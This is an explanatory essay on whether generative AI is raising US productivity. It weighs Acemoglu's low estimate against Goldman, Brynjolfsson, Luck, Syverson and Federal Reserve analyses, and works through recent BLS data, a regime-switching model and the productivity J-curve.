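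Anthropic ran the same kind of calculation with data on how people use Claude. According to *AI Economics* (2026), the result was 0.7–1.8 percentage points a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. Anthropic sells Claude, and people presumably choose to give it the tasks where it helps most. Still, the result confirms that a calculation based on Hulten's theorem does not have to produce a small estimate.

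### Do the inputs fit the agents of 2026?

The experiments behind Acemoglu's 27% tested chatbots and writing assistants from 2023. In 2026 firms can also use agents, AI systems that carry out a whole task in many steps. Newer studies have found similar average gains. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman's economists found an average productivity gain of 23–29% where firms had adopted generative AI, with a median of 16% in academic studies. Arnon's average is about 25%. But these studies mostly concern people working with an assistant, and an agent that does the task itself could save far more labor.

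The saving is smaller if people have to check the work or wait for something else. *AI Economics* gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to meet clients and wait for court dates. Neil Thompson, whose MIT lab carried out the computer-vision study, said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that a spreadsheet does a narrow job with complete reliability, while AI does many jobs but is much harder to make fully reliable. He said AI therefore works better as a tool than as a step that a firm can leave unchecked.

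Exposure has probably risen too, since the ratings date from the time of GPT-4. Without better robots, it can't rise above about half of US work, because Acemoglu estimates that the rest is physical tasks. If AI could do all of the non-physical half and nothing else changed, his formula would give a productivity gain of 1.7%.

The 23% looks like the weakest of the three inputs. A firm often has to train a vision system for its own products and premises, which is expensive for one small task, whereas millions of people can use the same language model with little adaptation. Thompson still expects slow adoption, because even a capable AI needs access to the right information, such as medical records, and must be cheap enough to run. He thinks large businesses will automate well before small ones, and that many less valuable tasks will take a long time to automate or never be automated. These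 are good reasons to expect a share below 100%, but not 23% in particular.

Suppose AI can do 40% of work, half of this is worth automating, and agents save three-quarters of the labor cost. TFP then rises by 8%, close to Goldman's 9.2%. Nobody has shown that agents save nearly that much across the economy, but these assumptions are easier to imagine in 2026 than they were in 2024.

### Acemoglu's position in 2026

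Acemoglu still expects a TFP gain of roughly 0.55% over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks and GDP rising by 1% or 1.5%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. Because the decade now ends about two years later than in his original forecast, the same estimate is slightly more pessimistic, despite the progress in between. Hemmadi (2026), in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*, reports that in April Acemoglu also rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years.

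Acemoglu said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that agents had not changed his mind because most employers need reliable applications that ordinary staff can use, something like a Microsoft Office for AI, and he did not yet see any. Without such products, each firm has to write its own instructions for the AI and check the results, which takes time and expertise. He made an exception for coding, where parts of the work are routine and engineers know how to direct AI and correct its mistakes. Agents could help developers build the missing applications, and he thought the next year or so might show whether agents can do work that involves judgment, such as middle management.

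This is a claim about products, and it could quickly become outdated. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research fits Acemoglu's exception for coding, but it also includes research decisions that he would class as hard.

In Lichtenberg's interview, Acemoglu said that huge gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, which he does not think is near. He sees more promise in AI that lets workers do things they could not do before. He compared this to podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. He would like to see, for example, a tool that finds the best research in a field, ignores the worst, explains how that research applies to the problem at hand and lets the user question it.

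Acemoglu said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that AI of this kind needs high-quality data from each field, and that companies are not investing enough in it. He gives 2–4% as an upper limit on job losses over the next five years, but expects larger losses over the next 10 to 15 if companies keep concentrating on replacing workers. His low forecast depends partly on what AI companies choose to build. His 0.66% estimate excludes new tasks, so the gain could exceed it if companies built the tools he recommends, even with all three of his inputs correct.

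## What do the productivity data show so far, and whom do they favor?

Labor productivity in the US nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government and nonprofits, rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth since the end of 2019 still averages 2.2% a year, the figure Jefferson gave in February, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is 0.7 percentage points above the previous business cycle's 1.5%. AI is unlikely to have caused the whole increase, because productivity growth picked up before many firms were using it. If it had, AI would already be adding about half as much to growth as Goldman Sachs forecast and ten times as much as Acemoglu did.

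The quarterly figures vary widely, and the Bureau often revises them. The table's figures for the winter of 2025–26 come from *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a May speech by Alberto Musalem (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Quarter | Productivity growth, annual rate | Earlier estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.2% | 4.9% |
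| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.6% | 2.8%, then 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% (preliminary) | |

Someone arguing that there is a boom could cite the first or last row, and a skeptic could cite the middle. Revisions to the data are often larger than the yearly effect Acemoglu expects, so economists can't use a single quarter to distinguish between the forecasts.

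### Brynjolfsson's take-off

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI's effect on productivity had finally become visible. According to *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), his evidence was a new jobs report, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Yet forecasters' running estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%. He called producing more output with fewer workers than previously thought "the hallmark of productivity growth", as quoted in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026). Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He concluded that firms were moving from an investment phase, in which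 they prepare to use AI, to a "harvest phase".

He also warned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. He said that many businesses still made little use of AI, but that he had found a small group of heavy users whose agents took hours to finish work that used to take weeks.

The official estimate for 2025 was lower. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* puts growth at 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics later trimmed the figure to 2.1%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. These estimates already account for the missing jobs. In March the Bureau lowered its count of hours worked, but not output, for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025, which raised productivity. But 403,000 jobs are only about a quarter of 1% of US payrolls, so the revision was too small to make an ordinary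 year's growth remarkable. The fourth quarter was also weaker than Brynjolfsson had assumed, with business output growing at an annual rate of 1.5%.

Productivity rose 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, which is close to his figure. But it grew faster in 2024, when fewer firms had AI and the tools were worse. That is a problem for his account, because growth should have sped up in 2025 if that was when the gains from AI began to arrive.

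The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that the GDP growth Brynjolfsson cites could come from building data centers rather than from using AI. It also points out that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

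### Did firms just have too many workers?

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, starts from nearly the same facts as Brynjolfsson but draws the opposite conclusion. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he compares the years through 2025 with 2013–2019. Output grew at about the same pace in both periods, but annual growth in labor input was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the later one, which is enough to account for the entire pickup in productivity.

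Luck thinks firms were shedding workers whom they had kept on in 2020 and 2021 because they hoped demand would recover. Suppose a firm has 110 employees and enough work for 100. When it lets ten go, output per worker rises 10% without any new technology. The gain happens once, and it may reverse if the firm starts hiring again.

Luck tested this by comparing industries. Those that had kept the most surplus labor through 2021 cut the growth of their hours most after 2022. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut back or which became more productive. When he put surplus labor and AI exposure into the same regression, only surplus labor predicted the cuts.

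He makes two further comparisons. In the internet boom of 1995–2000, output growth rose to about 5% a year from a norm of 3%, whereas the recent pickup looks more like the recovery after 2009, when productivity rose because firms employed fewer people. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco also publishes a version of TFP that removes the effect of working the same people and machines harder. It grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew about 2.5%. (The resemblance to Acemoglu's 0.07 points is a coincidence, since he was estimating AI's addition to TFP growth and this is all of it.)

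The industry test is the best part of the case because it tests two explanations against each other. But Luck's detailed figures on industry productivity stop in 2024, before firms could buy capable agents, and he says they rule out only effects large enough to move whole industries by then. Surplus labor also becomes a weaker explanation with time, since a firm can lay off its extra workers only once and growth has now been fast for more than four years. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose because output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours grew at 0.1%. By Luck's standard, that looks more like a technology boom, if it lasts.

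Governments' plans already depend on the answer. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office included a gain from AI in its main projection for the first time. Luck calculates that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher than expected over ten years if the recent productivity growth proves temporary.

### A pickup that began too early

Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago dates the acceleration to mid-2022 in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization. That was before ChatGPT's release, and AI investment was still small compared with the economy, so Syverson doubts that AI alone started the pickup. The timing better fits the unusual rate at which Americans were changing jobs and founding businesses as the pandemic eased. AI could still have become the main cause later, as other causes faded. But he puts productivity growth since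 mid-2022 at about 2.2% a year, and growth in the latest year was 2.1%, so if AI's contribution has been rising, the contribution from other sources must have been falling.

Syverson also compared sectors to see whether those where more firms use AI had larger increases in their contributions to national productivity growth. He calculated each contribution by multiplying the sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked. AI adoption is highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors with higher adoption, but the correlation is weak enough that chance could explain it. Retail weakens the correlation, because its productivity growth sped up a lot although few retailers use AI. The correlation more than doubles without retail, but Syverson admits that excluding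 retail puts him on "thin statistical ice". His comparison also runs from 2019 to 2025, so about half of that period comes before generative AI.

The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, is the best place to look for an early effect of AI. Output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The increase was also well above the sector's own average of 7.68% since 2010.

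The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of real GDP. An extra six points of growth in 7% of the economy adds about 0.4 points to national growth. That would be several times Acemoglu's yearly figure if AI were responsible for all of it, which is doubtful. Data centers belong to this sector and need very few staff, so output per worker rises as companies build more of them, whether or not they help customers do useful work. Technology firms had also hired too many people in the pandemic. Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics thinks this explains the earlier job cuts but not the later ones, which continued while the industry boomed. He concludes that AI is already contributing a lot to productivity growth.

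Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), by contrast, find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They did most of the work in June 2026. AI use is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms use it lightly or not at all, which helps explain the small effect. They also find small, mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers.

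They still think AI has all the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, already speeds up research, and will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. Goldman Sachs did not expect a measurable effect on US GDP until 2027. So nearly everyone in the debate predicted a small effect in 2026, including people who disagree about how large it will be in 2035.

### One chance in four

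Musalem calls himself "an AI and productivity optimist", but in May he said the evidence for a lasting acceleration was inconclusive. His staff estimated a 25% probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026.

They used a method that the economists James Kahn and Robert Rich published in 2007. It assumes that the underlying trend seldom switches between two states, high growth and low growth. Recessions, recoveries and measurement errors hide the current state, so Kahn and Rich look at wages and consumer spending as well as output per hour, since all three should follow the same trend in the long run. If output per hour jumps and the others don't, the jump is probably temporary. Each quarter, the model updates each state's probability based on how likely the latest figures would be in that state.

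A simplified example with productivity alone shows why the estimate moves slowly. Suppose that growth averages 3% in the high state and 1.5% in the low one, and that a typical quarter misses its average by 3 points in either direction. With normally distributed errors, a reading of *x* changes the odds of the high state by this factor:

exp( [(*x* − 1.5)² − (*x* − 3)²] ÷ (2 × 3²) )

Productivity growth of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 multiplies the odds by 1.25, which raises a starting probability of 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to only 29%. It would take about five quarters like that in a row to reach even odds.

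So the 25% probability partly reflects noise in the data, and a real acceleration could go unrecognized for a year or more. The estimate also predates the two latest quarters, both of which were stronger than the one before. The model includes nothing about AI, so a high probability would mean only that productivity was growing fast, and economists would still have to find out why.

Musalem credits most of the recovery since the pandemic to firms investing in many kinds of automation in response to rising costs. He expects those gains to fade sooner than gains from a transformative technology would.

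### Building data centers and using AI

AI can raise GDP in two ways that people often confuse. Spending on data centers adds to demand immediately. Later, if the AI is useful, other firms produce more with the workers they have. Baily, Brynjolfsson, Acemoglu and the others are trying to forecast only this second effect, which is the productivity gain.

Even the first effect is smaller than the sums spent suggest, because GDP counts only what a country produces:

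GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $7 billion on foreign chips and equipment, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $7 billion, so US GDP rises by $3 billion. Most data center spending does go to imports, according to the economist Jason Furman in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He estimates that data center construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Goldman Sachs economists found that AI investment contributed almost nothing to US growth in 2025.

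These estimates weaken The Decoder's objection to Brynjolfsson. Productivity is almost 5% higher than it would have been if it had kept growing at 1.5% a year since 2019. A building boom worth 0.3% of GDP can explain very little of that difference, especially since construction also takes labor. The boom is also poor evidence that AI works.

Carollo and colleagues find that data centers have driven up the cost of memory chips and other parts, and that AI's effects on prices have been large enough to raise headline inflation. Musalem also attributes price pressure to electricity and to extra spending by households whose shares have gained value. He compares the promise of AI to a "news shock" that makes people spend before the extra output exists. Wessel had raised the same problem with Jefferson. Musalem thinks the Fed should resist the inflation now and cut interest rates later if the productivity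 gains arrive.

### The J-curve, and what would count against it

Brynjolfsson's talk of investment and harvest comes from the productivity J-curve, which he developed with Daniel Rock and Syverson. The retraining and reorganization that come with a new technology are an investment, but statisticians seldom record them as one. If ten employees spend a year reorganizing their company around AI, statisticians count their hours but not what they produced, whereas an office built in that time would count as output.

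Take a firm with 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It assigns five of them to reorganization:

| Year | Units sold | Reorganization, in units | True output | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| During | 95 | 5 | 100 | 95 |
| After | 110 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Measured productivity falls 5%, although the firm is as productive as before. The measure then rises almost 16%, but the true gain is 10%. Economists also overestimate technical progress in the final year, because part of the 110 units is a return on an unrecorded investment.

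Syverson warns that with earlier technologies, measured productivity could understate actual productivity for well over a decade, by a cumulative total of more than 10%. The national figures therefore can't contradict the theory for a long time, because it can explain slow growth as the early dip and fast growth as the later gains.

Other evidence could test the J-curve explanation. If it is right, firms' records of their time and budgets should show a lot of training and reorganization. If they don't, there is no hidden investment to produce later gains. The firms that reorganized first should also pull ahead of similar firms that only bought the software. Once firms stop increasing this kind of spending, the benefits of what they have already built should outweigh it in the productivity figures. If measured growth is still ordinary several years after that, the J-curve is the wrong explanation.

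The US figures so far don't look much like a J-curve. Productivity grew quickly from mid-2022 on, when firms should have been investing in AI and measured productivity should have sagged. Most firms had barely started on AI, so other causes of growth may have hidden a small dip, but a dip that small would also mean few gains to come yet. The harvest of gains that Brynjolfsson describes would also have begun about three years after ChatGPT's release, far sooner than with the technologies he and Syverson studied.

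### A bet on the decade

Brynjolfsson has a public bet on productivity with Robert Gordon, the pessimist whose views Wessel described on the radio in 2017. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year so far, so he is comfortably ahead. He would win even if growth slowed to about 1% a year for the rest of the period, which is below the rate in the sluggish years before the pandemic.

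Gordon could lose the bet and still be right about AI, because the bet is about productivity growth from any cause. Brynjolfsson built up much of his lead before generative AI could have had much effect, and he would also win if the growth came from the surge in new businesses or from Luck's surplus workers.

Forecasts of AI's effect remain very far apart. In a February 2026 talk, Nick Bloom of Stanford University contrasted Acemoglu's total of 0.5% over a decade with the 10–20% a year projected by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, according to Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026). Bloom suggested that, with so little precedent, managers' expectations might be the best data available. Most economists are much closer to Acemoglu than to Amodei. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median forecast was economic growth of 2.5% a year through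 2030. That figure includes growth in hours worked, so it is consistent with productivity growing at about its recent pace but not with a dramatic acceleration.
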